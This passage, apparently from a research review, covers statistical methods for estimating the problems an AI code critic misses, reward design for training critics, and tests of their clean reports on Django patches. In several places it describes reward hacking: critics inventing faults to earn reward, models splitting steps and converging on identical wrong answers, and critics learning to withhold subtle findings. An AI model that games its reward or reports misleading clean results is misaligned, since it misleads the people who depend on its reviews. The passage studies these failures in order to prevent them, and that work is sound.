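The evidence from human inspections is encouraging but limited. Takamatsu and colleagues describe the early tests. In 1992, Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but nobody knew how many defects those documents had. Briand and colleagues later tested the method on four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, using data from 25 professionals in two experiments. Kläs and colleagues report that capture-recapture was more accurate than extrapolating from the pace at which inspectors found defects.

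Kläs and colleagues proposed a method for companies with too few inspectors or records. It combines data from past projects with experts' judgement of what makes a project prone to errors and what makes its checks effective. In a case study of requirements for space software, its predictions were off by 30% on average, compared with 77% for the best method that used data alone. A company could do something similar with records of how often its critic has missed problems.

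Matching findings is difficult when critics describe the same fault in different words. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, avoid matching by using only the number of defects that each of two inspectors finds in each of many items. They calculate the covariance, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together. If the inspectors average four and seven defects per item and the covariance is 2.8, the items have about ten defects each (4 × 7 / 2.8).

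With 100 simulated items, these estimates were typically off from the true average of ten by about 2.5, and with 500 items, by about one. But the method assumes that the number of defects varies between items only by chance. Longer files have more defects and get more comments from both critics, which raises the covariance and makes the estimate too low.

### Planting defects

A developer can also plant known defects and see how many the critic finds. Suppose the developer adds 20 defects to a copy of the code, and the critic finds 15 of them along with nine real problems. The critic seems to find 75% of defects, so the code has about 12 real problems (9 / 0.75), and the critic missed about three of them.

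Planting defects requires only one critic, but the estimate assumes that the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant the kinds of defect they can think of, and a critic can probably think of those too. If the real problems are harder to find, more than three remain. The sample is also small. A critic that finds 15 of 20 planted defects could have a true recall anywhere from 51% to 91%, so between one and nine real problems could remain even if the planted ones are typical.

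Adding more defects to a file would make the measurement more precise, but it could change how the critic behaves. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with different numbers of security flaws. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. In *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found a similar drop on 20,000 files.

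Suppose a developer measures a recall of 39% on files crowded with planted defects, then applies it to the nine real problems the critic found in the original code. The estimated total would be 23 problems, 14 of them missed. But if the critic finds 91% of problems when there are few of them, it has missed only about one. Planting just one or two defects in each of several copies of the code is safer.

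### Will the next report be new?

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next report will be about something new, rather than how many problems remain. The statistician I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing. If n is the number of reports and s is the number of bugs that appear in exactly one of them, the estimated chance is

s / n.

Suppose users of a new app send 200 bug reports, and six of the bugs are reported only once. The chance that the next report is about a new bug is 6/200, or 3%. This is because, if you set aside each report in turn, exactly six of them describe a bug that doesn't appear in the other 199.

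Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend s/n to developers deciding whether to release software. They argue that it errs on the safe side by overstating the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered bug, but it does so only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. s/n was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual samples, so a single result is not a safe upper limit. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%.

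The method assumes that the reports are a random sample of what future users will experience, which is false if the testers are more expert than ordinary users, because they will meet different bugs. The reports must also include duplicates. If a bug tracker merges them, every bug appears once and the formula gives 100%. The result applies only to the tested version, since fixing a crash on the login page may expose bugs that nobody could reach before.

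s/n improves on a simple count of bugs by giving more weight to those that many people encounter. Ten bugs in an obscure menu may trouble fewer users than one on the login page. But s/n doesn't measure harm, and a bug that exposes customers' data can be important even if hardly anyone ever triggers it.

If the reports come from repeated runs of a critic, the method estimates how likely the critic is to raise something new. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran models five times on the same small web applications and compared their findings with those of a conventional security scanner. The models reported 161 findings that the scanner did not, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. Each round of runs therefore added an average of 16 findings that no other round had, and a sixth round should add slightly fewer. By contrast, of the 158 findings that matched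 the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs.

The 80 one-off findings may include false alarms and real flaws that the scanner missed. Snyk, which makes the scanner, says it had no independent record of which flaws were real. In any case, a low chance of new findings would mean only that the critic had begun to repeat itself, and it could still be missing a serious flaw every time.

### Stopping after a run of nothing new

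A simpler approach is to stop after a fixed number of attempts in a row find nothing new. *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested such a rule on 218 projects in which companies paid large numbers of people online to test their software. In the median project, the rule would have found 91% of the bugs at about half the cost. It did better than five rules based on capture-recapture, which stopped when the number of bugs found equalled the estimated total.

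These results overstate how well a countdown works, because the 91% counts only bugs found by the end of the project. In 19 of the projects, discoveries stopped for a while and then rose sharply again, so a manager who had stopped looking during the pause would have missed many bugs.

People who search large collections of documents have the same problem. Lawyers in a lawsuit may have to find nearly every relevant document among hundreds of thousands, and medical researchers writing a systematic review need to find nearly every relevant study. Software usually ranks the documents by how relevant they look, and people read from the top until they decide to stop.

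Suppose the readers stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant and their order is random, the next 50 will all be irrelevant with probability 0.99^50, or 61%. With 10,000 documents unread, the readers would probably stop soon and miss about 100 relevant ones. Ranking the documents can make this worse, because software that doesn't recognise one kind of relevant document will put all documents of that kind near the bottom, after a long run of irrelevant ones.

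A random sample of the unread documents provides much better evidence. Lawyers call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". If a random sample of n unread documents contains no relevant ones, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that elusion is at most about 3/n. For a sample of 300, the limit is about 1%, because if 1% of the unread documents were relevant, the sample would contain none of them only 0.99^300, or about 5%, of the time.

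Recall can be low even when elusion is low. If 50,000 documents are unread and up to 1% of them are relevant, the readers could have missed 500. If they had found 1,000 relevant documents before they stopped, those 500 would be a third of the total. The rule assumes that whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant document. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Another mistake is to keep testing until a test succeeds. If 1% of the unread documents are relevant, each new random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none, so a team that draws ten samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes the same bias in a common stopping rule, where the team labels a random sample before the review, tracks what share of the sample's relevant documents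 the review has found, and stops when that share reaches a target.

Under this rule, the team stops as soon as the estimated recall is high enough, which is often when chance has made the estimate too high. In one of the paper's examples, all the documents are relevant and the target is 50% recall, but with a sample of ten, the average recall at the stopping point would be only about 45%. Lewis and colleagues correct the bias with a rule that never requires the team to find more than one extra sampled document before stopping. They also offer a stricter rule, which takes the sample size into account, for guaranteeing the target recall at a stated level of confidence. Such guarantees matter in court, where judges have penalised parties for missing a recall target they had promised to meet.

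The same approach could work for a critic that has reviewed a large codebase. An expert could examine 300 randomly chosen functions in which the critic raised nothing. If none has an important problem, probably fewer than 1% of all such functions do. But the expert would have to find every important problem in the sample, which is much harder than recognising a relevant document. Checking functions one at a time could also miss faults that involve several functions, each of which looks correct alone. The double payment, for example, might depend on how the refund code, the payment library and the bank's system work together.

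### Counting only what matters

All of these methods have trouble with minor faults, because critics can keep finding them almost indefinitely. When Luna's runs kept producing new findings, an estimate of everything left to find would have risen with almost every run. Even serious faults may not run out in large programs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in security research, calls it an open question whether finding vulnerabilities eventually depletes them. It cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, undisclosed vulnerabilities each year. So little overlap suggests a large supply, but could also mean that researchers look in different places.

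Good-Turing still works when the supply of problems is unlimited, because it estimates only the chance that the next finding is new. Estimating how many problems remain makes sense only for problems above some threshold of importance, and only if there are a limited number of those. Suppose two critics each make 60 findings about a program and share 12. The simple formula gives a total of 300 problems, which is little help to a developer. But if only eight of one critic's findings and six of the other's are important problems, and they share four of those, the formula gives a total of 12 important problems, of which the critics have found ten.

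Whoever is responsible for the work has to set this threshold before seeing the findings. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss a problem as minor because only one critic raised it. In the first example, calling seven of the unshared findings minor would have reduced the estimated number of missed problems from four to 0.3, just as if those findings had been false. To prevent this, the person who sorts the findings shouldn't know how many critics reported each one.

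A strict threshold leaves few findings, so an estimate for a single code change will usually be too uncertain to use, but a company can combine many changes. Suppose that across 50 changes one critic finds 80 important problems, another finds 60, and 40 of these are the same. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 120, with a 95% range of 105 to 134. Together the critics found 100, so if the method's assumptions are true, they missed between 0.1 and 0.7 important problems per change. If neither critic ever considers slow banks, the estimate leaves out every bug like the double payment, and the true number is higher.

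## How can a critic be trained to say that nothing important remains?

A single code change yields too few findings to estimate what a critic missed, so the developer has to rely on the critic's own report that nothing important remains. People training the critic can try to make that report reliable through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many reviews, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write reviews like those that scored well. Whether the model learns to stop objecting depends on the reward it gets for a review that raises no objections.

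### The reward for silence

Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 for each finding that somebody confirms as an important problem, and 0 for any other finding. A finding with probability p of being confirmed then has an expected reward of p. Silence gets 0, so the critic does best by always raising something, even a wild guess.

Now suppose it also loses L for each false alarm or nitpick. A finding is then worth p − (1 − p)L, and the critic should raise it only when

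p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9.

The earlier formula for when a comment is worth making also gives the right penalty, L. A confirmed finding gains the reader S − V, the time saved minus the time spent checking, and a wrong one loses V + F, so L = (V + F)/(S − V). For the hour-long bug, L is 15/55, or 0.27, which gives the same 21% threshold. A less serious bug needs a larger L, so a single penalty for every finding would make the critic withhold too many serious problems or report too many small ones.

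Too large a penalty can train a critic never to comment. If 30% of an untrained critic's findings are right and L = 3, its average finding scores 0.3 − 2.1, or −1.8, and the quickest way to improve its score is to stop commenting. Once it stops, it cannot learn that a finding that is 90% likely to be right would score 0.6 on average. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the findings improve should reduce this risk.

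Rewarding a critic for each finding also encourages it to split one bug into five comments. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw similar tricks in models they trained to solve maths problems. When part of the reward was the share of steps that a critic accepted, the models broke simple operations into many tiny steps. When the formula divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. A critic rewarded only for precision could likewise make one safe comment and stop, so the reward has to count each problem once and still give the critic a reason to report a second one.

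### Right scores for invented faults

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek found this loophole while training a critic of mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

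The critic listed a proof's faults and then gave its own score, s′. Its reward depended on how close this was to the mathematicians' score, s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A second reward, R_format, was 1 if the answer contained both the list and the score, and 0 otherwise.

Neither reward depends on whether the listed faults exist. Suppose step 4 of a proof divides by a number that could be zero. A critic that scores the proof 0 because of an imaginary mistake in step 2 still earns full reward, so training makes invented mistakes more likely.

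To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to grade the critic's analyses, and trained another model on the grades. This model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, became part of the critic's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Since the terms are multiplied, a correct score backed only by invented faults now earns no reward. On held-out validation proofs, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier accepts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that even agreement with a stronger judge does not establish that a verdict is correct.

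The same check helped a model to judge its own proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model with a fatally flawed proof gets nothing for rating it perfect, but up to 0.24 for identifying its real faults. If the proof is perfect, the model gets 1 for rating it perfect and 0.76 for rating it fatally flawed.

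Expert graders judged that the final model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, and those 20 proofs passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the other four, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn when to give a clean report, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often such a report would be wrong.

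### Other ways to check the reasons

Kong and colleagues found the same gap between verdicts and reasons in university-level mathematics. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when counting just the rejections whose reasons agreed with the experts'. When they trained their own critic, they compared a reward for the verdict alone with one that also graded the reasons. Grading the reasons cut the share of invalid proofs that the critic accepted from 32.7% to 27.9%, and the share of valid proofs it rejected barely changed. The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement is fewer than five proofs.

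In some fields, a simple rule can replace the checking model. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge whether an image matches its description and, if not, to draw a box around the faulty part. The reward was the overlap between this box and the correct one. With such a rule, a critic has less chance of raising its reward through persuasive wording, and computing the reward took about a thousandth of the time a checking model needed.

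The verdicts became only slightly more accurate. One model's accuracy rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes, to 0.670 with written explanations that another model checked, and to 0.680 when Zhang and colleagues trained the verdict and the box as separate tasks. A second model's accuracy rose from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes, 0.662 with written explanations and 0.668 with separate training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a combined reward gives a weak critic little practice at locating faults, because it rewards a good box only when the verdict is also right.

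For code, the equivalent of a box could be the line with the bug, or a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the corrected one. But a rule like this can reward a critic only for finding faults that somebody has already located.

### Why honesty earns the best score

All these rewards concern the critic's verdicts and findings. A clean report also needs the chance that an important problem remains, and a reward like DeepSeek's does not encourage a critic to state it honestly. Let q be the stated probability that there is an important problem beyond those the critic has listed, and let y be 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't. If the penalty is the distance between q and y and the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is

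0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This is smallest when q = 0, so the critic does best by claiming to be certain that nothing remains.

A proper scoring rule is one under which honesty gives the best expected score. The squared error, (q − y)², also called the Brier score, has this property. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

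The critic's stated probability, q, doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest answer gives the lowest average penalty. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20%, 0.20 for stating zero and 0.25 for stating 50%.

The critic can still cheat because it also chooses which findings to list. If it has found a serious bug, it can hide the bug, say that a problem certainly remains, and receive no penalty. The reward must therefore include credit for findings. If a confirmed finding adds 1 to the reward, the critic does better by reporting the bug, because an honest critic's average penalty for its remaining uncertainty, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25.

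*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for models that answer questions and state their confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

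The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, does not guarantee this. Its penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to what happened. An honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.1 − 0.325, or −0.225, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

The logarithmic penalty is also infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that then happens. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, avoided this by converting a critic's ratings, from 0 to 10, into probabilities between 10% and 90%. This distorts the ratings, because a critic that gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct scores best by rating it 8.75 rather than 8, and a critic at 90% or above scores best by rating it 10. The lost detail is serious for a clean report, because a reader needs to know whether the chance of a problem is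 9% or 0.1%.

### Models that state confidence or abstain

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that required facts from several passages. They removed some of the passages, so the model couldn't always know the answer. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Training | Questions like those in training | Other kinds of question |
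|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers, plus a simple probe for confidence | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correct answers, plus a separate confidence model | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correct answers minus squared error | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training for honest confidence lowered accuracy only slightly on the familiar questions (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). But on other questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points. A critic trained to be calibrated on one company's code might therefore be badly calibrated on another's. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the reward for honest confidence and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

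Those models judged their own answers, whereas *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trained a critic to judge programs written by another copy of the same model. The critic writes a short diagnosis and then a verdict of pass or fail. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "pass", and the correct verdict comes from running the program's tests. The main part of the training objective is a logarithmic score, which favours well-calibrated probabilities. Other parts reward the critic for ranking passing programs above failing ones and for naming the type of failure.

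The average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.213 for a critic that was only prompted to 0.061 for the trained one. The mean squared error fell from 0.246 to 0.137. The prompted critic had often expected plausible but wrong programs to pass, so the training corrected its tendency to wrongly report no problems as well as its needless objections.

An untrained critic's probabilities can be less accurate than a constant guess, even when its judgments contain some information. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) reports a small test in which a critic judged 22 answers, ten of them correct. The critic would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 71% of the time, but its squared error was 0.370. Giving every answer the same 45% probability of being correct would have reduced the error to 0.248.

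Garg and colleagues trained a critic that rates two solutions at a time. At first it gave high scores to almost everything. With training, it separated right from wrong solutions more clearly and gave steadier ratings, and it improved most notably at recognising when both solutions were wrong. These gains are useful, but they don't show that solutions rated 8 are right 80% of the time.

Abstaining is a simpler way to express doubt. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a trained critic to decide when a maths system should decline to answer. They scored the system 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The critic judged each candidate solution 16 times, and the system abstained if fewer than 20% of the verdicts on its chosen answer were favourable. With the smaller of two solvers, this gave an average score of 0.327, compared with 0.114 for a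 majority vote that always answered.

With these payoffs, a system should abstain when its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The 20% cut-off could still make sense, because the share of favourable verdicts is not the probability of being right. Yang and colleagues used the 1, −1, 0 scoring to measure the system, not to train the critic.

None of these experiments trained a critic to state the chance that it has missed an important problem. Cao and He came closest, but their critic predicts only whether a program will pass its tests. To train it to report that nothing important remains, a developer would need examples that someone had checked for important problems the tests miss.

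### Sound work in the training data

A critic can't learn when to give a clean report if its training data contains little clean work. About 75% of the solutions in one of Yang and colleagues' training sets were wrong, and the critic quickly learned to label nearly everything wrong. A critic can get 75% of the available reward that way without reading the solutions. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

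Kong and colleagues had similar trouble after adding difficult proofs to their training data, because most of those proofs were faulty. They then had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by stronger models.

| Training data | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original annotated proofs | 33.9% | 27.9% |
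| With more difficult proofs, mostly faulty | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| With repaired proofs as well | 18.6% | 23.0% |

The repaired proofs cut false rejections by more than half, while false acceptances rose by only about three points. No change to the reward affected false rejections as much.

Repairing a faulty proof also produces a pair that differs in only a few lines, which forces the critic to look at those lines. With unrelated examples, it may judge by length, style or difficulty instead. CriticGPT's training used the same idea in reverse, inserting bugs into existing answers. But if the repairs leave traces, such as extra explanation, the critic may learn to recognise repaired proofs instead of sound ones.

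If half of the training examples are faulty but only 10% of real code changes are, the critic's stated probabilities will be too high. Dividing the odds by nine corrects this. For example, a stated 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 3 to 63, or about 4.5%. Alternatively, the last stage of training can use the realistic proportion of faulty examples. That would be risky if the critic were rewarded only for correct verdicts, because it could be right 90% of the time by passing everything. With a squared-error penalty, a critic that always states 10% still has an average penalty of 0.09, which it can reduce by telling sound work from faulty.

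The examples also need labels for how important each flaw is. Kong and colleagues' experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate a proof, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They read each proof to the end because the first error they found was often not the one that mattered. A critic that doesn't make this distinction can find real flaws and still reach the wrong verdict. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. With such labels, the reward could include a small penalty for a true comment about a misspelt name in the refund code.

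### Prompts, filters and probes

The simplest alternative to training is to instruct the critic to stay silent unless a problem is serious. Trębacz and colleagues found that stricter instructions raised precision but lowered recall, while training for code review improved both. Kong and colleagues' results also favour training. On 94 proofs, a prompted GPT-5.5 rejected 36.8% of the valid ones and accepted 20.0% of the invalid ones. Their much smaller trained critic, reading each of the same proofs once, rejected half as many valid ones and accepted slightly more invalid ones, though it had the advantage of training on proofs of the same kind.

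A second pass that filters the critic's findings is a better substitute. Shao and colleagues observed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so a model can often recognise a false alarm that it would have raised itself. But filtering can't show how many problems the critic missed.

How the second pass works also matters. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues used AI checks to label the steps of maths solutions, then trained critics on the labels. Critics trained on majority votes from 16 independent checks of each step scored 3.6 to 5.9 points higher than those trained on single checks. Having the checking model criticise and revise its own first attempt gained as little as 1.9 points, though it took far less computation.

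A developer could get the probability in a clean report by fitting a simple probe to the critic's internal activity, without changing the critic. In Damani and colleagues' table, this removed most of the miscalibration on familiar questions but little on unfamiliar ones. It may therefore suit a team that reviews one kind of code and has records of past mistakes, but not a vendor whose critic reviews code from many customers.

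### What the labels leave out

Under a proper scoring rule, a critic scores best by predicting the labels, even if they differ from the truth. Records of bugs found after a change was released are a useful source of labels because they show which faults mattered in practice. One example is Paina and colleagues' collection of bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months. But if only 60% of important problems come to light in that time, a perfectly trained critic will put the chance of an important problem at 18% when it is really 30%.

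Someone who knows that 60% of faults emerge can correct for the rest by dividing by 0.6, but this doesn't work when a whole class of faults stays hidden. Customers the shop pays twice have little reason to complain, so the double payment might never enter the records. The critic would then earn its best score by saying that code that pays twice has no problem.

Labels made by AI have the same weakness. In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, an automatic process replaced the mathematicians and labelled a proof as perfect if repeated checks found no genuine fault. These labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but if the repeated checks all missed a flaw, the critic would have learned to approve similar flaws. Labelling a solution by whether its final answer is correct doesn't avoid this problem either. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues found that a checker with access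 to the correct answer tended to accept flawed steps when the solution reached that answer, and to reject sound steps when it didn't.

Rewarding critics for agreeing with one another would be worse. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues tried an equivalent reward on models that solve maths problems, and after 150 training steps the models had learned to give identical wrong answers. Critics could earn the maximum reward by always reporting no problems.

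Human raters introduce a different bias. Suppose they confirm 90% of true findings that are easy to check but only 40% of those that are hard, and count the rest as false. With L = 1, a hard finding that is certainly true earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. The critic learns not to report subtle problems, so its clean reports become less reliable even as raters become more satisfied with it. It would help to give raters more time, ask the critic for a failing test, and leave a finding unscored when the rater can't tell whether it's true. These measures won't help if the raters are wrong about what matters, because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a better judge doesn't fix a badly specified goal.

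Finally, a critic in use gets feedback mainly on the findings it posts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes the same limitation in a system that routes messages: sending a message to one department shows whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been. If a critic wrongly learns to hold back warnings about slow banks, no developer will see those warnings and report that they were correct. The critic's own developers can check the findings it held back by sending experts a random sample, mixed with posted findings so the experts don't know which is which. They also need experts to search a sample of the work that got clean reports, because the critic may have missed the most important problems entirely.

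## How can a statement that nothing important remains be tested?

Testing a critic's statements that nothing important remains requires measuring what share of them were made about work that still had an important problem. This share is the critic's false omission rate. It depends on how often the critic passes faulty work, how often it passes sound work, and what share of the work was faulty to begin with.

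### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang tested critics on patches whose faults are hard to see in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). They used 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix issues in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

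Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. They could read the whole repository, run code and write their own tests. They were told to fail a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered, so passing a patch meant claiming that nothing important was wrong with it.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches passed (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
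|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

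All three models passed fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, although Sonnet's improvement fell just short of the study's standard of evidence. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, it passed 18 patches without any recorded thinking, and six of those were wrong. Even the most careful setting passed 45% of the wrong patches.

Most critics that reviewed short programs and hardware designs had the opposite problem and rejected too much. The choice of patches probably explains some of the difference, because a patch that already passes a benchmark's tests has few obvious faults left.

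### Defects that critics noticed and passed

Across the nine settings, the critics passed wrong patches 290 times. In 163 of these reviews, the critic named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway. In 21 it only hedged, and in 106 it raised no concern at all. In 111 of the 290 reviews, the critic's comments described the defect that made the patch wrong.

So if the patches really were wrong, the critic found the defect in at least 38% of the wrong passes but decided that it didn't matter. In these cases, a lower reporting threshold might help more than a longer search.

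A tester also has to decide what counts as a clean report. A merge gate that checks only the verdict would have let the patch through in all 290 cases, though a developer who read the comments would have found the defect described in 111 of them. If only a pass with no concerns counts as clean, the critics gave clean reports in 106 of their 495 reviews of wrong patches, or 21%. Shen and colleagues didn't sort the comments on correct patches in the same way, so we can't tell how many of those patches would get a clean report by this stricter definition.

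Some of the 290 passes may have been right. An AI model reviewed the 55 wrong patches and judged that in 32 cases the issue did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked, and that in only six cases it did. Opus at high effort passed 17 of the 32 but only one of the six. A critic that notices an odd case and finds nothing about it in the issue may be correct to pass the patch. Without the 32 disputed patches, Opus at high effort passed eight of 23, or 35%, and the evidence no longer clearly shows that effort helps any of the models.

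The disputes arise because the stricter tests are based on Django's official fix, so a patch that solves the issue differently can fail them. Opus also seemed to have memorised many of the official fixes. Given only the issue, it could reproduce all of the fix's new lines for 38 of 67 issues. At high effort, it passed 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully memorised, compared with 31% for those it had partly memorised. The results might therefore differ on private code.

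Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which makes software that has an AI reviewer check every change before it goes through. This gives them an interest in the subject, although their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote the product. A bigger weakness is that Claude models also sorted the comments and judged the requirements, and no person checked those judgements.

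### From error rates to wrong clean reports

A critic that passes 45% of wrong patches doesn't give 45% wrong clean reports, because most of the patches it sees may be sound. Let w be the prevalence, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. By Bayes' rule, the false omission rate is

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − r)).

Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's own tests. Opus at high effort accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches (45.5%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (5.7%). If these rates held for 1,000 patches that pass the benchmark's tests, 167 would be wrong, and Opus would pass 76 of them. It would also pass 785 of the 833 correct ones, so 76 of its 861 passes, or 8.8%, would be wrong.

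Without any review, 16.7% of the patches would be wrong, so a pass from Opus cuts the risk roughly in half. Whatever the initial risk, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by a/(1 − r), which is 0.48 for Opus at high effort and 0.71 at low effort.

| Wrong before review | Wrong among those passed at low effort | Wrong among those passed at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
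| 5% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 16.7% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 23.4% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 41.6% | 32.5% |

A company whose patches are 99% correct could truthfully report that 99.5% of its clean reports are right, even though its critic passes nearly half of the wrong patches. Another company could use the same critic on careless work and find that a third of its clean reports are wrong. A published false omission rate is therefore of little use without the prevalence of wrong patches and the critic's false acceptance rate. A team that knows the critic's error rates can calculate the false omission rate for its own work once experts have estimated the prevalence from a random sample of its changes.

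With only 55 wrong patches, the true false acceptance rate could be from about 33% to 58%, which would put the false omission rate between 7% and 11% at a prevalence of 16.7%. Leaving out the disputed patches lowers the 8.8% estimate to 6.9%. The true prevalence may also be below 16.7%, because that figure comes from the same strict tests.

### A test protocol

A test of clean reports needs sound work as well as faulty work, or a critic could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It helps to use pairs that differ mainly in the fault, as Mahmud did with hardware designs. A critic that rejects every design judges half of them correctly but never both in a pair. GPT-4.1 judged 70% of the designs correctly but got both right in only 40% of the pairs.

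The test should include natural faults. Mahmud compared bugs that code-writing models had made by accident with bugs planted by a program, for example by swapping one operator for another. On the same 42 designs, the 12 critics missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only nine of 504 planted ones. At a prevalence of 16.7%, the false omission rate would be 1.4% for natural bugs and about 0.4% for planted ones, so a test that used only planted bugs would understate the rate about threefold. Planted faults are still useful for testing dangerous problems that are too rare to collect.

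The difficulty of a test also depends on how its natural faults were discovered. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught some before a change went in, and others came to light only later. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the first kind in its top five comments, but only 64.2% of the second. It is most important for a clean report to rule out the second kind, so a test built from problems that human reviewers caught would be too easy. The AI reviewers also did much worse on one company's private code, where they more often needed to know about the rest of the project.

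Somebody should decide which faults are important before the critic sees the work. Shen and colleagues had planned to record before any review whether each issue required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. They did so only after the Opus reviews, and the status of 32 patches is now in dispute. The test should also report results by severity. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-5.2 critic that rechecked its own review caught 45.8% of the high-severity bugs but 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. A clean report from that critic is therefore better evidence against a high-severity bug than against a medium-severity one.

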